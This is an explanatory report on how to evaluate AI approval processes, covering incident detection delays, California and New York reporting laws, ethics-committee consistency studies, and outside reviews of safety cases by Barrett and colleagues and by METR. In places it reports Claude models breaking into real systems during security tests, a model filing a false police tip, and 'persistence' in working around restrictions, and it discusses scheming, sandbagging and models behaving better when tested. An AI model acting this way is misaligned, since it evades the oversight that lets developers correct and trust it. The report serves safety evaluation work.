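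The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Officers then found that the submission had been in the site's records all along, marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. The published accounts don't give the date Anthropic discovered the tip, so it isn't known how much of the 81 days passed before the discovery and how much after.

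The case is an example of delay, not evidence that an approval process failed. The model acted during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, and the accounts contain no mention of a review that approved the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this group of incidents as minimal.

More serious events took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had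 internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Even a search that weak would have only a 4% chance of missing five others, so a large number of missed incidents is unlikely.

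All of this depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts. A company whose product runs on a customer's own computers may have no records, and would then learn of a harm only if the customer noticed it.

### Reporting deadlines

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

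New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The second condition means a developer can't delay its report until it is certain.

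Both deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. If Anthropic's January break-in had been a reportable incident, a report within 15 days of its discovery in August would have met California's deadline. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours speeds up reporting by 12 days, less than 2% of a two-year detection delay. Discovery depends on how hard developers look, and a deadline that starts at discovery puts no pressure on them to look. SB 53 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to incidents.

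The laws also cover very little of what an ordinary approval process handles. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over \$1 billion in damage
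- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Neither a false police tip nor a faulty radiology summary that led to one patient's injury would fit any of these, although Microsoft's reviewers would want to know about the injury.

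### Gaps in the public record

Outside researchers won't see most of the reports that developers do file. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a state portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. It could show how many incidents Cal OES had reviewed, but not which company's review had approved the model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contains a similar exemption and requires the first summary in 2028.

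The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies mainly on news coverage, which favours incidents that are dramatic or involve famous companies and leaves out harms that victims never connect to an AI system. Such a collection also can't show how frequent incidents are relative to the number of users, which is often secret. Ten reports about a product with a thousand users would be a far higher rate of reported incidents than ten about a product with ten million.

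Even the mature databases for medical devices are incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched American adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing about 826 of the 903 AI devices. Some of those devices surely had no problems, but others may have had problems that nobody reported or that a search by name missed. For 18 devices, the coded problems included "insufficient information". Manufacturers recalled half of these devices, so the uninformative reports didn't mean that little was wrong.

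Companies could close one gap themselves by attaching the approval case number to every product they release and every complaint they log. This would cost almost nothing and would show which complaints concern products that passed the review, so the company could later count how often the review missed a problem.

### Old cases and new systems

By the end of 2028, an organisation with a two-year median delay will have seen about 70% of the harms from cases it approved in 2025. By then it may no longer run the same process on the same sort of product, a change statisticians call drift. Microsoft rewrote its standard within the year, and over 30% of its recent sensitive cases involved agents or similar features. SB 53 and the New York bill require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year.

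Drift in the submitted cases or the approved products makes a change in the number of harms hard to interpret. If teams start submitting twice as many harmful cases and reviewers catch the same share as before, the number of misses doubles. Someone who looks only at the harms will conclude that the reviewers have got worse. A supplier might also replace the model behind an approved product a year after the review. If the new model causes harm, the original reviewers may not have missed anything. The failure may lie in a rule that allowed the replacement without a new case.

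An organisation can use only recent cases, which are relevant but few and mostly censored, or add older ones, which have known outcomes but may describe a process that no longer exists. One compromise is to give older cases less weight. Suppose each year's cases count half as much as those of the year after, and every year had 450 approvals with no recorded harm:

| Year of approval | Share of harms visible | Equivalent cases with known outcomes | Weight | Equivalent cases after weighting |
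|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year just ended | 15% | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| One year earlier | 40% | 181 | 1/2 | 91 |
| Two years earlier | 58% | 260 | 1/4 | 65 |
| Three years earlier | 70% | 316 | 1/8 | 39 |
| Four years earlier | 79% | 355 | 1/16 | 22 |

Giving older cases less weight reduces the five-year record from the equivalent of about 1,180 cases with known outcomes to 287, which raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.25% to about 1%. Adding earlier years hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of years without harm would count as only about 312 cases, less than one year's volume. If relevance fades this quickly, a company can never learn its current harm rate precisely by waiting.

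The weight of one half is invented, and the right number can't be estimated from the record of harms, because there are too few harms to show how fast things are changing. It is probably better to choose weights by kind of case. A meeting summariser approved in 2023 may be a good guide to one submitted today, but it is a poor guide to an agent that can send emails and spend money. Weighting this way leaves fewer cases to judge agents by. If 30% of 450 cases involve agents and the company treats them as having no relevant history, it has only those 135 cases. At the end of the year they are equivalent to about 21 cases with known outcomes, and finding no harm among them is consistent with a harm rate of up to 14%.

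Organisations can at least document the changes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company also recorded which version of its rules applied to each case and which version of the model it approved, it could later tell whether a decision was bad when it was made or was good then and became outdated.

### Minor incidents as early signals

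Serious harms are rare and slow to appear, so one alternative is to count near misses, which are more common. A near miss here is an event after release that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The Philadelphia tip might qualify, since a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or sent them after an innocent person.

Counting minor incidents would shorten an evaluation. At 450 cases a year, the trial described earlier would take 21 years to show that review halves a serious harm rate of 1%. Showing that review halves a minor incident rate of 10% would take about 430 cases in each group, or just under two years. But the quicker result can substitute for the slower one only if review also reduces serious harms. Reviewers who catch clumsy wording but miss dangerous advice would still score well on minor incidents.

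Medical evidence partly supports the link between lesser warnings and later serious ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* looked at antibody drugs that received a boxed warning after approval. In 14 of 19 instances, the label already carried a lesser warning about the danger, added a median of 3.6 years before the boxed one. But the study started from the serious warnings and worked backwards, so it doesn't show how many lesser warnings ever become serious, which a regulator needs to know when deciding what to do about a new one.

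Ren and colleagues' data can be read forwards:

| Where safety reports or notices appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reports and European notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| American reports only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices with any report or notice, ten times the share among the rest. The study doesn't establish that the reports came before the recalls, which they would have to do to be a strong warning sign. Manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, so a notice may be another record of the recall. The American reports come partly from doctors and other users, so they are less likely to duplicate a recall, but they had the weaker association. Some of the 56 devices with reports but no recall may have avoided one because the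 manufacturer fixed the fault in time.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report or notice, so a lack of minor incidents is poor evidence that no serious problem will follow.

Whether a device has been clinically tested is known on the day of approval and may help predict recalls. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study behind them and 7.8% of those without one. In their adjusted analysis, the association was weaker and the range of uncertainty included no effect. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for factors such as the type of manufacturer. An organisation could record how good the evidence in each submission was and check whether submissions with weak evidence lead to more problems later.

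The number of near misses also depends on how many people look for them and feel free to report them, so counts from different periods are comparable only if the effort to find and report them stays the same. Anthropic began searching far more transcripts at around the time it was trying to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often, so a longer list of incidents doesn't mean its models had become more dangerous.

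Near misses are probably more useful for finding causes than for measuring the harm rate. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it should stop. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training in response. Reviewers can test the next agent for this fault right away, whereas it would take years to learn how often the fault leads to serious harm.

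## Giving the same case to several boards: evidence from ethics committees

Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, decide whether a study on people may go ahead. They have had half a century to learn from the outcomes of their decisions. Congress made them a condition of federal funding for medical and behavioural research in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board's duties include checking that researchers will explain the risks to participants and get their informed consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

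Many hospitals also have another kind of ethics committee, which advises doctors and families when they disagree about a patient's treatment but usually can't forbid anything. Nobody has established how well either kind works.

### Inspectors who check the minutes

The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards, run by about 1,800 organisations, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two agencies inspect the boards. The FDA covers trials of the products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the health department, HHS, conducts or funds.

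| Fiscal years 2010 to 2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | 1,469 | 29 |
| Inspections prompted by a complaint or earlier problem | 130 | 59 |
| Average per year, both kinds | 133 | 7 |

More than 1,600 organisations run boards that review HHS-funded research. At seven inspections a year, OHRP would need about 230 years to visit each of them once. The FDA later calculated that inspecting every board every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times its current number. It decided to guarantee a visit every five years only to independent boards, which don't belong to a hospital or university. GAO notes that independent boards review about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards the FDA selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024.

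More inspections wouldn't necessarily show whether the boards make good decisions. The FDA found serious violations in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found at least one violation in 52% of its routine inspections. These rates are hard to compare, because the FDA's covers only its most serious category and OHRP's is based on just 29 inspections. The most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board could get both of these right and still approve a dangerous study.

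GAO found that neither agency had assessed whether boards protect people, although federal bodies had been recommending such assessments since 1998. There was no validated way to measure this protection. A board is also only one of several safeguards, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of the researchers, the sponsor and the institution. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to find a measure. Its suggestions included audits by members of other boards, surveys of participants, and mock applications. In GAO's own undercover test in 2009, one board had approved an application involving a fictitious device.

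### An answer made of proxies

OHRP passed the question to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP). SACHRP (2023) recommended more money for inspections, along with accreditation, peer review and training, but acknowledged that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". For example, a board whose staff have all passed a certification exam may still be too overworked to read applications properly.

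SACHRP also explained why it couldn't offer something better. The abuses that led to the creation of the boards appear to have become less common, but better-educated researchers and more openness in medicine might be the reason. Without a randomised trial or something similar, nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the boards. AI approval processes have the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and decades of experience with ethics committees haven't solved it.

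Little has happened since. OHRP and the FDA formed a working group in October 2023 and collected comments from 21 other agencies and departments. GAO lists its recommendation as only partly addressed and records no progress after June 2024. HHS terminated the advisory committee on 31 March 2025. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025) reported that cuts had left OHRP with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. A campaign group's *NIH Vigils Newsletter 6/21/26* (27 UNIHTED, 2026) gave the same number a year later. HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering revising the research rules to reduce the burden on researchers and boards. None of the changes it gives as examples would measure whether boards work.

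*Quality Standards for HRECs and their Host Institutions* (2026), from the Australian Government Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes plans for national standards and an accreditation scheme for ethics committees. By SACHRP's reasoning, accreditation would be another proxy.

### The same application, 15 times

England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 ethics committees, has a quicker way to learn something about them than waiting for harm. With the researchers' permission, it takes a real application that has already been reviewed and sends copies to about 20 committees. Each committee reviews the application at a normal meeting and returns its minutes, which analysts compare.

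In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises and a third case in which a research team had submitted a real trial to 12 committees without telling them about the comparison. A "provisional" opinion, the most common kind, means the committee wants changes or more information before it decides.

| Study | Favourable or provisional | Unfavourable | Chance that two of the committees agreed | Average consistency score |
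|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 9 | 6 | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with parents | 15 | 5 | 61% | 0.35 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 9 | 3 | 59% | 0.32 |

The percentages come from counting pairs of committees. Fifteen committees form 105 pairs, and in the herbal study the two committees gave the same kind of opinion in 51 of those pairs (49%), about as often as two coin tosses match.

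The first two rows probably exaggerate the disagreement. Those committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers. Some seemed to overcompensate by raising many issues, while others raised oddly few. In the feeding trial, the committees could ask questions. One approved the trial immediately, one refused it, and ten asked for written answers, which satisfied eight of them. The other two refused. All three committees that refused did so because they considered it unethical to enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

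Trace and Kolstoe also wanted a number for how far the committees raised the same issues. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if about half of the committees or more had raised it. A committee's consistency score is

$$\frac{\text{top themes the committee raised}}{\text{all themes the committee raised}}$$

A score of 1 means that the committee raised nothing unusual. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

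This score is a poor measure of quality. In the herbal study, one committee raised nine themes, four of them top themes, and scored 0.44. Another raised seven of the eight top themes but scored only 0.19 because it also raised 30 other points, which may reflect thoroughness or fussiness. A committee would also score lower for being the only one to spot a fatal flaw. The score depends on how finely the analysts divide the themes too, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.35 is hard to interpret. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that the herbal study scored lowest because it was the most contentious, and they advise comparing committees within an exercise rather than between exercises.

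### Australia's mock application

Australian researchers tried the method with an invented application to use data from a fictional 2018 trial. The proposed study was about the quality of life of parents of very premature babies. In one version, the parents had agreed to future uses of their data. In the other, the original consent form didn't mention future use, so the applicants asked the board to waive consent.

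McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren presented *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research* at a conference in December 2025. Its results were even more scattered than the English ones.

| Version of the application | Approved | Revisions or more information | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents had agreed to future use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consent form silent on future use | 0 | 10 | 2 |

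The first row shows as much disagreement as six boards can have. But the sample is small and self-selected. The researchers invited 188 boards, 34 agreed to take part and 18 returned their records. Most of those that dropped out had received the version with consent. There are also too few boards to show that consent made approval more likely. If the wording had made no difference, both approvals would still have come from the six boards with the consent version about 10% of the time.

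*Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity* (Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein, 2025) gives more detail on the same exercise. Some boards seemed to treat it as a test of how many problems they could find, which would have made them harsher than usual. The board with the lowest consistency score, 0.17, was highly confident that other boards would agree with its decision, so reviewers' confidence may be a poor measure of whether an approval process works.

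The boards' comments also show that they disagreed about different kinds of question. In comments on whether removing names had made the data anonymous, boards accepted the claim 35% of the time and disputed it 35% of the time. A specialist could answer this question by trying to identify people in such a dataset. Whether it was practicable to contact the parents again is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on how much effort the rules require. One board opposed sharing patient data with outsiders in general. Whether a hospital should do so is a question of values, which experiments cannot settle.

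### What a split vote proves

If an application has one right answer, a split vote means at least one committee was wrong. In the herbal study, either the six committees that refused were wrong or the nine that didn't were. Across the three English studies, 14 of 47 committees were in the minority, so at least 30% of the opinions would have been wrong, rising to 70% if the minority was right every time. Calculating this range doesn't require knowing the right answers, so there is no need to wait for outcomes. But the range describes three difficult applications, and provisional opinions may later become refusals.

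The assumption that each case has one right answer can also be disputed. SACHRP argues that the principles boards apply (respect for people, doing good and justice) carry equal moral weight and can conflict, so two boards may be justified in reaching different decisions on the same study. Warren similarly argues, in *Same Data, Different Decisions*, published by ARDC, the Australian body that supported the mock application, that some decisions should reflect local circumstances, though she wants every board to apply the same ethical and legal framework. This reasoning can justify the decisions of the three committees that rejected opt-out consent, but not a board's mistake about whether a dataset is anonymous or reviewers' failure to notice that an AI agent can spend a customer's money.

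Agreement proves much less than disagreement does. Suppose every board catches a share $c$ of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Two boards then agree on a harmful case with probability

$$c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

This is 68% when $c$ is 80% and also when $c$ is 20%, because boards that usually miss harmful cases usually miss them together. The good and poor reviewers in the earlier example would therefore agree with their colleagues equally often on harmful cases.

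On ordinary submissions, bad boards can agree with each other more often than good ones. Two boards that approve everything always agree. If 1% of cases are harmful, two boards that each catch 80% of the harmful cases and block a random 10% of the harmless ones agree about 82% of the time. An organisation that rewards its panels for agreeing may end up with panels that approve everything.

Statisticians can estimate how many harmful cases two panels both missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two panels separately review the same cases, and each blocks 80 that experts confirm are harmful, including 64 that both panels blocked. The second panel caught 64 of the 80 harmful cases that the first panel caught, so its estimated catch rate is 80%. The estimated total number of harmful cases is $80 \times 80 / 64 = 100$, which includes four that neither panel caught.

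That could count misses without waiting for harm, but only if the panels make unrelated mistakes. If both panels miss the same 20 harmful cases because neither understands a certain kind of attack, their lists of 80 will be identical and the method will give a catch rate of 100%. Panels with the same training, guidance and precedents are likely to share mistakes like this. The method also needs many harmful cases, and experts to judge the blocked cases.

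An American trial shows how hard it can be to recognise an error that many boards share. From 2004 to 2009, 22 sites compared a lower and a higher range of oxygen levels for premature babies. Both ranges were within professional guidelines. Babies in the lower range had less of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. At the time, each site would normally have needed its own board's approval, so many boards probably accepted the trial. According to GAO, OHRP concluded in 2013 that the consent documents approved at the lead site had left out reasonably foreseeable risks. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it worked out how boards should define "reasonably foreseeable", and by January 2023 it still hadn't finished the guidance. The boards may therefore have all made the same error, but the regulator had no settled reference standard to judge them against.

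### More cases, fewer boards

Showing that boards disagree takes little work. If 30% of boards would refuse an application, sending it to ten of them will reveal a disagreement 97% of the time. Measuring how often boards disagree in general takes far more work, and the English exercises, with 12 to 20 committees per study, weren't designed to do that.

The number of cases matters more than the number of boards because some cases are easy and others are divisive. Suppose all boards agree on 60% of cases and might as well toss a coin on the other 40%. Two boards then agree 80% of the time on average. To measure that figure to within 5 percentage points, an organisation would need:

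| Boards per case | Cases | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 246 | 492 |
| 3 | 144 | 432 |
| 5 | 108 | 540 |
| 15 | 94 | 1,410 |

Of the options here, sending each case to three boards requires the fewest reviews for a given precision. The three English studies used 47 reviews, which under these assumptions would measure general agreement only to within about 28 points. Sending 16 studies to three committees each would have taken 48 reviews and roughly halved the margin. These figures are for an organisation that picks new boards for each case from a large pool. If the same three boards review everything, the result applies only to those boards.

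The mix of cases matters too. Across the three English studies, the average refusal rate was 30%. Two committees that each refused 30% of studies at random would agree 58% of the time ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$), and the real committees agreed 56% of the time on average. These figures give no sign that the committees could tell a better study from a worse one. However, the three studies may have been about equally contentious, in which case even excellent committees would have looked random. To test whether committees can tell good applications from bad ones, an exercise has to include some that are clearly acceptable and some that are clearly not.

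England's committees have enough capacity for a proper measurement. Each considers about six studies at its monthly meeting, and together they consider roughly 4,800 a year. If each case needs three reviews and the original counts as one, 144 cases would require 288 extra reviews, or 6% of a year's work. For a company with 450 cases a year, the same number would add 64% to its reviewers' workload. The company would also have to set up separate panels and stop them from conferring before they vote.

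At a 1% base rate, those 144 cases would include only one or two harmful ones, so the result would mostly show how well reviewers agree about harmless products. Measuring agreement on harmful cases to the same precision would take 144 harmful cases, about as many as measuring the catch rate. Shared cases are therefore better for finding unclear rules than for estimating how much harm gets through. For example, if three panels disagree about whether a feature counts as surveillance, the company can rewrite its definition the following week.

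### Trials of ethics consultation

Unlike research boards, hospital ethics committees have been studied in randomised trials. The best known is Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues (2003), *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*. It included 551 patients in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals, all of whom were the subject of a conflict over values, such as whether to continue life support. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to be offered an ethics consultation or to receive usual care.

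Death rates in the two groups were about the same. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there, including 1.4 fewer in intensive care, and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who gave an opinion, 87% said the consultations helped.

A trial of this size could find an effect because every patient contributes a number of days, whereas most cases contribute nothing to a count of rare harms. But the number of days doesn't show whether the advice was right. Three fewer days of treatment is a good result if the patient was dying and wouldn't have wanted it, but a bad one if the patient wanted every possible day and the consultant talked the family out of it. The study's title calls the treatment "nonbeneficial", though families and doctors were often arguing about exactly that. The similar death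 rates are some reassurance that consultations didn't hasten the deaths of people who would have recovered, though 551 patients are too few to rule out a small effect.

The 87% isn't evidence of good advice either, because people may value a calm conversation whatever the consultant recommends, and patients who died can't say whether the decision was right.

A later trial didn't find that consultation significantly shortened stays. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck and colleagues (2014) tested a programme that brought in an ethicist once a patient had been in intensive care for at least five days, whether or not anyone had reported a conflict. Perhaps consultation helps only when there is a dispute to resolve. Comparing treatment with wishes the patients had recorded beforehand would come closer than length of stay to measuring whether the advice was right.

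### Outcomes or good deliberation

Some researchers think committees should have to show results. In *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) argue that audits and accreditation cover mainly structure and process, so they can't show how committees affect research. They suggest asking participants and their communities what they want from ethics review, then measuring whether they get it. They also suggest checking whether researchers follow a committee's instructions. The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) also wants evidence of benefits. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts its web pages, says that the burdens of ethics review are well studied but its benefits are not, partly because it is easier to document a harm that happened than one that a board prevented.

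The other view is that a good board deliberates well. SACHRP adopted a definition in which trained, well-supported members "carefully deliberate" on a study's ethics and legality without imposing excessive burdens. It also proposed judging boards by whether they are reasonable, for instance whether they explain their decisions, justify departures from earlier ones and avoid clearly wrong answers. Someone who disagrees with a reasonable decision should at least be able to understand the board's point of view. SACHRP admits that reasonableness would be very hard to measure consistently.

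Outcomes alone are an unreliable way to judge a board, because research involves risk and a participant can come to harm in a study that the board was right to approve. The deaths in the oxygen trial don't prove that approving it was a mistake, since doctors were already using both ranges and didn't know which was safer. SACHRP also worries that boards would focus on whatever is measured, as schools teach to the test. A board scored on consistency could raise its score by sticking to a standard list of concerns and keeping quiet about anything unusual.

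But deliberation is a weak standard unless somebody shows that it leads to better decisions, and the shared-case exercises give reason to doubt that it does. Trace and Kolstoe could find no clear reason why discussions that looked similar in the minutes ended in different opinions. The minutes may have left out the reason, in which case inspectors can't judge the deliberation by reading them. Or the difference may have been arbitrary, which would mean that careful deliberation protects participants less than it seems to.

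The two sides agree on more than this suggests. SACHRP asked for grants to develop better measures of effectiveness. It also took its definition of a good board from a paper on how hard it is to define board quality, led by Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of AEREO's founders. They still disagree about how to judge boards until someone finds a good outcome measure, and perhaps about whether anyone will.

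How to judge an AI approval process probably depends on the kind of harm it reviews. Whether a medical tool will give dangerous advice is mostly a factual question, so a panel that gets it wrong has failed, however good its discussion was. A city's decision to use facial recognition in a public square is largely a question of values, and fair procedure and clear reasons may be the most that anyone can ask of its reviewers. Coleman and Bouësseau's check on whether people follow instructions is useful in both cases. The quality of a review hardly matters if the product team didn't add the safeguards its reviewers required, and a company can find out within weeks whether it did.

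## Reviewing the argument for safety instead of waiting for outcomes

An ethics committee often doesn't record in its minutes why it approved one study and refused another. In a safety case, by contrast, the developer writes down a claim about a system, a step-by-step argument for the claim, and evidence for the steps. Reviewers can then look for mistakes in the argument before anyone uses the system, instead of waiting to see whether it hurts somebody.

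### Claims and defeaters

Reviewers attack a safety case by searching for defeaters, which are reasons that would undo one of its steps. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent pay its invoices. (The example is invented.)

| Part of the safety case | What the company writes | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't lose us more than \$10,000 a day | We plan to run 40 copies of the agent |
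| Argument | Every payment it makes goes through a server with a \$10,000 daily limit | It can also edit suppliers' bank details, so payments made by staff could go to the wrong account |
| Evidence | The server enforced the limit in all 500 tests | The engineers tested an older version of the server |

A defeater is only a doubt until somebody investigates it. The company may be able to refute it, for instance by showing that the two versions of the server enforce the limit the same way. If not, the company can change the system, narrow the claim, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. If it does none of these, the argument fails, even if the agent never loses any money.

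This kind of review is most attractive where harm is too rare to count. The flaw with the bank details might cause a loss once in ten years, but a good reviewer could find it in an afternoon. The review also suits frontier developers such as OpenAI, which has argued for safety cases but releases too few models to collect hundreds of outcomes. However, reviewers find only the flaws they think of.

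### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind first argues that to cause severe harm when used inside the company, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

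Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic, made its own map of the routes to severe harm, and judged how strongly the tests supported the claims. It also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against important parts of the original.

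The reviewers had trouble working out what the safety case covered. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of over \$1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case had played a part in the decision to release the model or was only research.

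They also found evidence against the first step, DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm. Two faulty software releases caused disasters without any stealth. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated \$2 billion or more. In 2012 a deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and led to losses of more than \$460 million.

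CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's losses were less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, though, whereas DeepMind's paper is mostly about a model that hides what it is doing. The examples count more against the paper's diagram of the argument, which includes the claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and doesn't mention scheming.

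On the second step, the reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

The reviewers' list of doubts, or defeaters, includes at least nine from DeepMind's own paper and at least nine new ones. One new doubt is that the tests mostly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent has tools and other software around it that could help it escape notice.

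The review might have taken much less than four person-months, since many of its final concerns were already in the team's notes from the first reading. The reviewers write that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. As it was, DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The company may have risk analyses it hasn't released, so some of the gaps may exist only in the published paper.

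The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find these problems. But one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, and the team didn't compare it with another method. They acknowledge that some members were new to safety cases, that the team set out to show the system was unsafe, and that it applied the standards for a real deployment decision. They think the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and not just DeepMind.

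An approval process would struggle with the delay and staffing that this kind of review involves. The review appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case, which was meant to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. Reviewing 450 cases a year in the same way would take 150 full-time reviewers.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case to rely mainly on controls such as oversight, and less on the model's inability to do harm. Many defeaters that would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone matter less in the reworked case. How serious a flaw is therefore depends on what else supports the conclusion, so counting flaws is a poor way to measure how unsafe a system is.

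### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has published at least five reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from particular Claude models is low. METR had much closer contact with the developer than the DeepMind reviewers did.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. It considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. An earlier version listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, and Anthropic had addressed many of the others before publication.

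One of METR's questions exposed a probable factual error. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained to make its reasoning look good may learn to hide its real motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to take other answers largely on trust. It managed to interview only one employee, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models.

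The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and was quicker. METR sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks, and six days later Anthropic sent back a revised report that resolved two significant and six minor issues. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

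For that limit, Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic then contacted them about their answers. In March METR treated this as a minor issue and accepted that all five had changed their minds. By May, when it published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had learned that one of the five never directly gave a new answer, a flaw it had missed in March. It also noticed that the lowest probability on the form was "<50%", so even a unanimous result could hide a considerable risk.

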